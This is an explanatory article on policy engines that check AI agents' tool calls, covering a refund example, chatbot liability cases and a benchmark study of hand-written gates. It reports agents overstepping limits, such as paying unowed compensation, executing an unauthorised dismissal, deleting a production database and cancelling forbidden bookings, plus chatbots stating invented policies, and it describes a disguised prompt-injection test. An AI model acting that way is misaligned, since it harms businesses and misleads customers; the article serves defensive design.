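# Policy engines that govern what AI agents may do

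## Agents, guardrails and policy engines

A policy engine for AI agents is software, running outside the language model, that decides under an organisation's rules whether an action the model proposes may go ahead. Businesses now let language models issue refunds, change bookings and edit databases, where a mistake costs money. Amazon and Google both sell such checks as part of their agent platforms.

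Most of what follows uses the example of a shop that permits refunds under $500 within 90 days of the order. This is a business rule, a decision by the organisation about what it allows. The shop has put an agent in charge of customer service and wants the agent to follow the rule.

### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools to carry out a task. The model only produces text and, as Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* puts it, "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function and supplies the arguments. Other software then runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation.

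Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $640 coat. The program around the model sends it the customer's message and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a call to look up order 1182. The program runs the lookup in the shop's database, adds the result, including the price and order date, to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model, which outputs refund(1182, 640). If the refund tool is permissive, meaning it carries out any well-formed request, the money leaves the shop's account. The model then writes a message telling the customer that the payment is on its way, and the loop stops because the message contains no tool call.

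When an agent requests a payment, ordinary software holds the request before the payment is made. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is when to decide whether the agent has permission. The alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on.

### Three places to put the rule

The easiest option is to write the rule into the prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the customer's message. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An instruction in a prompt makes the right action more likely but does not guarantee it.

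Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, measured how well such an instruction works. They had coding models build support agents for a fictional airline, then tested the agents on simulated customers. One customer asked about a change fee and added a line, disguised as a system command, that ordered the agent to issue a $500 credit. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to redirect it. No agent issued the credit in any of 144 attempts.

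Another customer simply asked politely for compensation that the airline didn't owe, and asked the agent to skip the usual steps. The airline had cancelled the flight five days ahead, and its policy offered compensation only for cancellations with less than 72 hours' notice. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts. In 31 of the 36 attempts, the agent had the compensation rule in its files, and it still paid in 23 of those. A third customer asked for a refund on his sister's booking as a family exception, and agents granted it in 34 of 36 attempts.

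These figures come from agents that all ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The benchmark's instructions also prohibited code from making decisions on its own, which discouraged the builders from putting a hard eligibility check inside the refund tool. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a business relies on the model's judgement to apply the rule, but doesn't compare that approach with a policy engine.

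Agents can also break explicit rules when given longer rulebooks. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, and the day's email included a dismissal order from a vice-president who was neither of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial examined. In one trial, it searched for the written authorisation, found none, and went ahead.

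Across the whole benchmark, the best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. This result is less bad than it sounds, because an agent failed a trial if it missed any one of the criteria, which averaged about thirteen per trial, and nearly three quarters of the criteria concern required work rather than forbidden acts. Scores are also rising. A month earlier, no configuration had passed more than 22% of trials.

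Better models will surely reduce the problem, but a model that applied the refund rule correctly 99% of the time would still get about 100 in 10,000 decisions wrong, and the shop could not tell beforehand which ones. Dishonest customers would look for the cases it gets wrong. Panavas and colleagues think models are getting better at following written policies, but still recommend hard controls outside the model for the near term.

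The shop could instead filter the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. Google's filter, Model Armor, scans users' prompts and tools' responses for prompt injections, leaks of sensitive data and harmful content, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*. Some filters are lists of forbidden words, which are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same decision. Others are models trained to recognise content such as hateful speech, and like any model, they can make mistakes or be tricked.

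Neither sort of filter helps the shop much. A polite request for $640 contains no abuse, secret or forbidden word, so the filter lets it through and leaves the refund decision to the model. Whether the shop should pay depends on the price of the coat and the date of the order, not on the wording of the request. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a checker for customer-service agents, treats company policy as a different problem from harmful content, largely for this reason. Its rules concern matters such as whether the customer confirmed a booking, "not the toxicity" of a message.

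People in the field use the word "guardrail" loosely. They apply it to training, instructions in the prompt and filters on text, and some apply it to any safeguard. In the narrower sense, a guardrail is a safeguard on what the model reads or writes.

The third option is to let the model request any action and to put the rule in the software that holds the request. When refund(1182, 640) arrives, a line of ordinary code compares 640 with the limit of 500 and refuses the refund. The comparison is the same whether the customer pleaded, the model misread the policy, or a web page contained an injection. InfoQ (2026) describes the same arrangement in a report on Amazon's system, where the model can only request a tool call, the engine allows or refuses it, and nothing the model writes takes part in enforcing that decision.

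### The engine and the enforcement point

In a check of this kind, the policy engine compares the proposed action with the rules and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point intercepts the action and carries out that decision. The terms come from network security. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency, defines a policy engine as the component that decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access to a resource, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces such decisions when a request comes in. Research papers on agents often use "policy decision point" for what vendors call a "policy engine".

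*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes one way to connect an agent to a policy engine. A software library wraps each tool function so that the engine checks every call before it runs. The same engine can also serve a gateway, a server that the agent's traffic passes through. Besides allowing or denying an action, the engine can hold it until a human approves it.

It is useful to distinguish the parts of the system because they fail separately. The engine may hold a faulty rule, or the rule may be correct but the agent may have another route to the payment system that bypasses the enforcement point. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation for Amazon's product, states that the product intercepts all agent traffic through its gateway. If a shop also gives its agent a direct connection to the bank, the product does not protect that connection.

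The engine can't check the 90-day half of the shop's rule from the tool call alone, because refund(1182, 640) contains an order number and an amount but no date. If the engine takes the order date from the model, a wrong date can get the wrong refund approved, and the shop is back to relying on the model. The engine has to get the date from the shop's own records instead. NIST calls a component that supplies the engine with facts a policy information point. Every rule that depends on something outside the tool call needs one, or something like it.

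### Why "above" guardrails

On a network diagram, a policy engine usually sits between an agent and whatever it communicates with, though people sometimes describe it as sitting above the agent's guardrails. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* places its gateway between users and agents, between agents and tools, and between one agent and another.

Surapani and colleagues rank the parties to an agent's action by authority. The human user and the organisation that deploys the agent come first, followed by the agent, any helper agents it starts, and finally the tools. A party "above" another has more authority, regardless of how the network is laid out. The organisation's rules bind the agent whatever it plans to do. They also limit what the agent may do for a user, who may request something the organisation prohibits.

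Policy engines can use the output of guardrails in their decisions. In Amazon's engine, a rule can allow or deny an action based partly on a content filter's score for a suspected prompt attack. The score may come from a fallible model, but the organisation's rule determines how it affects the decision.

Older access control mostly governed whether a user could reach a resource, such as a file of customer records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the policy engine's enforcement point to the action, so an agent allowed to read a customer's account can still be blocked from moving the customer's money.

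### From a whole system to a sum of money

Permissions can be coarse or fine. The coarsest apply to whole systems, so the shop's agent may connect to the order system but not to payroll. Finer permissions apply to single tools within the order system, so the agent can call the refund function but not the one that deletes a customer's account.

Rules about a tool's arguments are finer still, and the shop's $500 limit is one of them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which explains the language in which Amazon's customers write rules, has a similar example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to a limit. The description sets that limit at "$500 or less", but the code beneath it requires an amount below 500, as the shop's rule does. The code therefore doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, although the description does.

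A limit on each refund doesn't cap the total, because an agent can split $1,500 into four refunds of $375 and stay within the shop's rule every time. To cap the total, the engine needs a stateful rule, one whose decision depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example with bank transfers. The rule forbids a transfer that would bring the total over the last five minutes to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, the engine allows the first two and refuses the third.

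Amazon's engine keeps the running total only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can start again from zero by opening a new session. AWS warns that its limit on the number of calls has the same weakness and is not a security control against a determined caller. A shop worried about fraud would want to keep the running total somewhere the agent cannot reset it.

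### Principles from 1975

Most of this reasoning is half a century old. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of their examples was an airline whose reservation clerks might be allowed to make and cancel bookings but not to print a list of everyone on a flight. Surapani and colleagues say that no individual principle in their review is new.

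Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The shop's agent may well hold a credential that can refund any order for any amount. If a customer's message leads the agent to misuse that credential, the customer has in effect used authority that nobody gave them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A narrower credential limits what a customer can get the agent to do.

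Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny by default, blocking every action that no rule expressly permits. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the shop forgets to permit a legitimate action, the agent fails at its work and someone soon complains. If the shop instead allows everything it hasn't prohibited, a harmful action it forgot to prohibit will succeed and may go unnoticed for a long time. Amazon's engine denies by default, and Google's access rules block every connection that no rule explicitly allows.

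They also asked for simple mechanisms. A flaw that opens an unwanted path seldom shows up in normal use, so people have to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if the mechanism is small. A comparison of two numbers is easy to inspect this way, but a large language model is far too big. That is a reason to be wary of products that use a second language model, called a judge model, to check whether the first one's action follows the rules.

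The most demanding principle is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by requiring a decision at each tool call. For the shop, this covers every refund the agent tries to issue. It does not cover the agent's reply to the customer, because the reply is ordinary text in the loop described above, not a tool call. The agent can therefore still tell the customer that the shop will pay $640 when it is not allowed to issue that refund.

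## The chatbots that invented policy at Air Canada and Cursor

In a similar case in 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website described a refund that the airline did not offer. A passenger bought tickets relying on it, and the airline's staff then refused to pay the refund. Lawyers still compare newer cases with the resulting small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

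### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot said that customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date, and Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply.

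The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to another page of the same website with the real policy, which contradicted the reply. Air Canada did not consider requests for the fare once the passenger had travelled.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and a ticket home five days later for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed claiming the fare afterwards. Moffatt applied for it on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

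The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all of this.

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and it gave no reason for this. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" (Rivers's phrase, not the airline's), and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot is part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

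The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. For its third defence, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference between the fares paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (Two C$10 errors in the calculation, both against Moffatt, reduced this from C$670.88.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

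Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may well have written the false sentence as a scripted answer. The case is therefore good evidence about who pays when a chatbot misstates a rule, but not evidence that a language model made the rule up.

### Sam and the one-device rule

In April 2025, developers using Cursor, a coding assistant from Anysphere, found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

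Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI support bot. The user posted about the exchange on Hacker News and Reddit, which many developers read. The supposed rule mattered to them because they often work on several machines, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Michael Truell, a cofounder, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*. He said customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines, blamed a "front-line AI support bot" and apologised. The company had recently changed how it secured users' sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts.

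If a software fault had caused the logouts, the bot had presented it as a deliberate rule. The false answer would have been easy to believe because customers could see the logouts happening. The bot's human name, Sam, added to the confusion. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot.

Truell's admission is the strongest evidence in the case, since a company has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing mistake. The original Reddit post is gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists three press reports, one of which retells another, and an extract from The New York Times reports that "several" customers received the false rule. None of these accounts says how many customers cancelled or describes the documents and instructions the bot was working from.

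Neither case shows how often chatbots misstate company rules, because that would require knowing how many policy questions each bot answered and how many it got wrong. The tribunal had no reason to ask for these numbers, and reporters couldn't get them. Correct answers go unreported, and false ones come to light only when a customer notices the error and cares enough to complain. Moffatt pursued a claim of C$880 for over a year, which most people would not do, so many false answers probably go unreported too.

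### Who is responsible for what a chatbot says

The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal held no oral hearing, and the airline barely argued its main point. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow.

A German company, Aesthetify, argued the same point at length and lost in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026. Aesthetify is a cosmetic treatment business whose managing directors are two doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought the case and has published the judgment. Aesthetify's website had a chatbot that answered questions and let visitors book appointments. In April 2025, someone asked it whether Rick and Nick were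 specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, though neither had completed specialist training, and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. It also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claim about the two doctors. If that is true, the chatbot answered wrongly despite having accurate material, which should worry any business that hopes to prevent false answers by supplying the right documents.

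The court held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct because the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could set limits on it. After the association's first warning letter, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off and revised it. It added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The court took the ease of these changes as proof that the company had been in control. It said that even under Aesthetify's own legal theory, the company should have foreseen that patients would ask about qualifications and that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer.

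A guardrail fixed the problem because the false claim depended on a single word. A shop can't fix false claims about refunds the same way, because the word "refund" also appears in true answers.

Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The court replied that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes the false answer with leading questions. That would matter to a shop whose customers try to talk its agent into a promise.

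The court banned Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs of a trend and finds no similar decision in the United States. Under a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

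Regulators have been more direct than the courts. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In November, New Zealand's Commerce Commission gave an example almost identical to the Air Canada case. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that, under the existing Fair Trading Act, a business can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer.

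A Chinese court, by contrast, found a chatbot's provider not liable. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, then promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by two lawyers. The court held that the promise did not express the provider's will and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The provider had also displayed prominent notices that answers might be inaccurate. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that the false information had not affected any of Liang's later decisions.

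Moffatt won and Liang lost because Moffatt had a better reason to believe the chatbot's answer and lost money by relying on it. Moffatt had asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares and then spent over C$1,600. Liang wanted to enforce a promise from a general chatbot, and had spent nothing to get it. The subject of the promise doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the Hangzhou chatbot was also promising its provider's own money. A shop's customer service agent is much more like Air Canada's chatbot than Liang's.

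Not all courts take the Hangzhou view, even for general-purpose systems. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

Publicity sometimes settles these disputes before a court does. In 2026 a BMW dealership in Toronto used a chatbot named Quinn to negotiate buying back a car from a customer named Giacomelli. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after CBC News called. According to The Drive, the dealership's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the price the dealership was willing to pay.

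### False statements and unauthorised actions

An agent can take an unauthorised action, such as paying a refund that the rules forbid or changing a booking in a way the fare does not allow. It can also state a false rule. At both Air Canada and Cursor, the harm began when a chatbot stated a false rule, and nothing in either record suggests that the chatbot took any action.

Air Canada's control over refunds worked. Employees applied the real policy and refused Moffatt's application. A policy engine in front of a refund tool would have made the same decision. Moffatt would still have had two full-price tickets and a broken promise, and the tribunal would have had the same reasons to make the airline pay.

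At Cursor the false rule was stricter than the real one, so there was no payment to block. Mistakes in this direction are harder for a business to notice. If the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that the shop never refunds coats, the customer may give up. The agent then never calls the refund tool, so the policy engine has nothing to check, and its log doesn't show that the shop turned away someone it owed money.

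An agent's actions can also break a rule. In the benchmark by Devanathan and colleagues, agents paid compensation that the fictional airline did not owe, which broke the rule regardless of what they wrote to the customer.

Quinn's offer is harder to classify because an offer is a business decision made entirely in words. A dealership could require its agent to make every offer through a tool, and have a policy engine compare the price with the dealership's own valuation. That would stop the tool from issuing a formal offer at the wrong price, but the model could still type the same price into the chat, and a customer may not see much difference.

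The British guidance gives refund decisions and answers to customers' questions as separate examples but recommends much the same for both: testing the agent, having someone regularly review its exchanges with customers, and revising its prompts and workflows when it goes wrong. Regular review can find a false rule, but often only after customers have read it. To catch one earlier, software has to compare each reply with the company's rules before sending it, which is hard because a reply can be phrased in many ways. An unauthorised refund is easier to stop because the agent issues it through a tool call, which has a fixed form.

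## Four hand-written checks on an airline booking agent

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how much a business gains from checking tool calls with ordinary code. They put four checks in front of the booking tools of a simulated airline agent and compared its results with and without them. Each check, which they call a gate, runs automatically before a tool call and can block it. The four gates together make a small policy engine, and the code that holds each call until they have run is its enforcement point.

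### The simulated airline

The airline is part of τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy, six tools that read the database and six that change it. A second language model plays the customer and is given a goal, such as getting a particular booking cancelled. The test includes fifty airline tasks.

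A program scores each attempt by checking the database afterwards, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a results page from a company that sells access to many models. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of the correct tool calls. The program runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database, and the agent fails if the database it left behind differs in any way from that copy. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular figure. In one run, an agent correctly downgraded five bookings from business class but failed the task because it told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553.

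In many tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks. An agent that changes nothing but falsely tells the customer the booking is cancelled could also pass, because the program doesn't check the rest of the conversation. The scores measure agents' actions much better than their statements to customers.

A single success is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable when it handles the same request thousands of times. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The final score is the average over all tasks.

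Suppose an agent solves a task in four of five trials. Its pass^1 is 80%. There are ten ways to choose two of the five trials, and six of them include only successes, so its pass^2 is 60%. Its pass^5 is zero, because choosing all five trials includes the failure.

### Silent failures

Several of the airline's tools do not enforce its policy, which is only text in the agent's prompt. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it.

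Reddy and colleagues first tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 78% of its failures, which they call silent, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. A manager reading the transcript would see a customer make a request and the agent carry it out.

Other failures are easy to detect. In one of OpenRouter's runs, gpt-4o-mini tried to book a flight with payments that did not add up to the ticket price. The tool rejected the call, and the agent repeated it dozens of times until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. The customer got no ticket, but the airline would at least see from its error log that something had gone wrong.

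The 78% is better read as an upper limit on the failures that gates could prevent, because it can include failures in which the agent broke no rule. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight for a customer leaves the database wrong without causing an error, but no gate that checks company policy would catch that.

The agent was also inconsistent. Its pass^1 was 29.6% and its pass^5 was 8.0%, so it solved only four of the fifty tasks in all five trials. An airline can't fix this by retrying, because the transcript doesn't show which attempts went wrong, and the booking may already be lost by then.

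### What the gates check

Each gate is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current database. It returns allow or reject, with a reason for any rejection. It doesn't call a language model or change the database. The gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection blocks the call.

The cancellation gate looks up the reservation and checks the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip. The baggage gate uses the cabin and the customer's membership level to work out how many bags are free, then rejects updates that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy. The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers on a booking, which the policy never allows. The last gate rejects changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session.

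These four gates cover only part of the airline's policy. *NOMOS* (2026) generates gates automatically from a written policy and tests them against a separate set of sixteen hand-written rules for the same airline.

The gates take their facts from the airline's records, which matters most when a customer lies. In task 48, the customer wants to cancel and claims to have booked that morning, which would fall within a 24-hour cancellation window. The record shows the booking was made 13 days earlier, according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a software vendor's account of the task. Agents running on gpt-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 passed this task in all 16 attempts with the gates, while no setup without them passed more than one attempt in 16. A firmer instruction in the prompt might not have helped, because the model had been misled about the date and may already have understood the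 rule.

### One forbidden cancellation

In task 0, which is simpler, a customer wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3, a basic economy ticket. The customer booked it more than 24 hours ago and has no travel insurance, so the policy forbids the cancellation. OpenRouter published a run in which gpt-4o-mini retrieved these details, cancelled the reservation anyway, and promised the customer a $208 refund. In another run of the task, the same model refused to cancel.

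Neither run had gates. With the gates from Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the first run would change when the model proposed cancel_reservation(EHGLP3). The code around the tools would hold the call and run the gates. The read-before-writing gate would allow the call because the agent had already looked up the reservation. The cancellation gate would fetch the reservation from the database, find an uninsured basic economy ticket that was too old to cancel, and reject the call, so the cancellation tool would never run.

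The model then receives the rejection and the reason for it in place of the tool's result. It can tell the customer that the ticket can't be cancelled, look for something the policy does allow, or propose the same cancellation again and get the same rejection. Some agents get stuck at this point. In task 39, a gate repeatedly rejected gpt-4o-mini's calls, and the model failed all five trials.

The gates would not stop the model from promising the $208, much as Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt, and the benchmark would count such a run as a success.

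### How much the gates helped

Across all fifty tasks, with five trials of each, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and fifteen trials per task, the gain was 12.3 points. Consistency improved more, with the number of tasks the agent solved in all five trials rising from four to thirteen.

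The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same fifty tasks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on tasks built around that policy, so gates written for one set of tasks might do worse on another.

They also tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, at its default reasoning setting. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for this gain starts at just 0.4 points, and they did not repeat the test, so they call the result suggestive.

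If the gates caused these gains, the gains should appear mainly on tasks where a gate blocked something.

| Model and group of tasks | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

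The five-point rise for gpt-4o-mini on tasks where no gate fired is within the range of chance. It may also come partly from how the tasks were grouped, since a task is in this group only if the agent behaved well enough in every gated trial to avoid triggering a gate.

The gates produced a net gain of 31 successes, which is still modest next to the number of silent failures. Without gates, gpt-4o-mini failed 176 of 250 trials. If 78% of those failures were silent, that is about 137. The remaining silent failures were presumably a mix of mistakes that break no rule, violations of rules that the four gates don't cover, and runs in which the agent failed to recover from a rejection.

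The design also leaves open how much of the gain came from blocking the call and how much from explaining the rejection. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that rejects without a reason. They also did not test whether repeating the four rules forcefully in the prompt would help as much, which would matter to a business choosing between a better prompt and a set of gates.

### One good gate and one bad one

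Reddy and colleagues checked every rejection against the reference solution, counting it as correct if the solution did not make the blocked change and as false if it did. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they had tried but left out of the main set of four. For each gate, they also measured how the success rate changed when they removed it from the set of five.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct | Effect of removing the gate |
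|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was right every time. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, mostly blocking changes the agent should have made. Because its code always gives the same answer, it would repeat this mistake, and a real airline using it would have turned away one customer after another. Reddy and colleagues kept the baggage gate in their main results because dropping it after seeing the audit would have made the gates look better than the set they had chosen beforehand.

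Baggage rules may be harder to write down, since the right price depends on the cabin, the membership level and the number of bags. But an airline could easily find the error by running a new gate over a few hundred baggage changes that its staff had already approved and counting how many it would have blocked.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. That is plausible, since it made 161 of the 257 correct rejections and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But removing it lowered the rate by only two points, far less than the twelve-point gain from the whole set. With only fifty tasks, differences of a few points mean little, so the removal test is weak evidence about any single gate.

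The audit looked only at calls that the gates blocked, so a perfect record of rejections also doesn't show that the cancellation gate caught every forbidden cancellation.

With GPT-5.2, at least one gate fired in 43 of 250 trials. Reddy and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the stronger model still attempts forbidden changes. The model's success on those tasks doubled, which supports their interpretation, but the gates tested included the baggage gate, so some of the 43 may have been false alarms. On three tasks where gates fired, the model did worse with the gates than without them.

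### When a gate crashes

A gate is a program and can crash, for example because a record lacks a date. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, which means that if a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through. This keeps programming faults in the gates from blocking legitimate actions. It is reasonable in an experiment, because a crash leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the gate, and no real customer loses money.

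The opposite choice is to fail closed, which means blocking the call whenever the check can't finish. This is usually safer for the shop's refunds, because a dishonest customer who finds an order that crashes the refund gate could get any amount paid out if the gate failed open. Failing closed makes an honest customer with such an order wait, but the fault is more likely to be noticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about denying by default.

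Failing closed has a drawback when the fault is widespread. If the order database goes down, the agent can't issue any refunds. A shop could send the blocked refunds to an employee and let less important actions, such as adding a note to an order, fail open.

Designers sometimes let calls through even when nothing has crashed. JevAct, a system described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks proposed changes with a mixture of code and a judge model. It can reject two proposals, but the third goes ahead unchecked so that a mistaken check can't block the agent forever. After the second rejection, the system tells the model to answer the customer and stop calling the tool, but doesn't enforce this. Reddy and colleagues' gate would keep blocking an agent that repeatedly asked to cancel EHGLP3, while JevAct could eventually let the cancellation through.

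### Tools that already check

Gates did not help in τ²-bench's shop, where many of the tools already enforce the rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error and changes nothing unless the order is still pending and the reason for cancelling is valid, so a gate with the same rule only repeats the check.

Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight of the shop's tasks, and successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop is small enough to be chance, but they traced most of it to a bug in their gates. When an agent corrected a bad call and tried again, the gates blocked the corrected call, which the tool would have accepted, so even a redundant gate can cause failures.

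Not every airline tool is permissive either. In one of OpenRouter's runs, an agent tried to remove a passenger from a booking for two, and the tool itself returned a message that the number of passengers did not match. That may explain why removing the passenger gate did not lower the success rate, even though the gate was right nine times out of nine.

If a business can change the tool, the simplest solution is often to put the rule inside it. The shop could rewrite its refund function to refuse refunds of $500 or more. A separate gate makes more sense if another company supplies the tool, or if human staff use the same function and are allowed to approve larger refunds.

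Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which to repeat their result but did not find one. A suitable benchmark would need permissive tools, rules that code can check against the records, and customers who tempt the agent to break those rules. WorkBench, a test of office tasks, came closest, but only one of the five gates they tried there fired. Their evidence therefore comes from a single fictional airline. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how often customers ask for forbidden things. The same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they involve such requests.

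### Newer models

Current models do far better on the airline tasks than gpt-4o-mini did. In OpenRouter's results from early December 2026, GPT-5.1 ranks first at 80.0%. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models score above 80% on the airline, shop and telecoms tests. Success rates from different teams are hard to compare because changing the model that plays the customer changes the scores.

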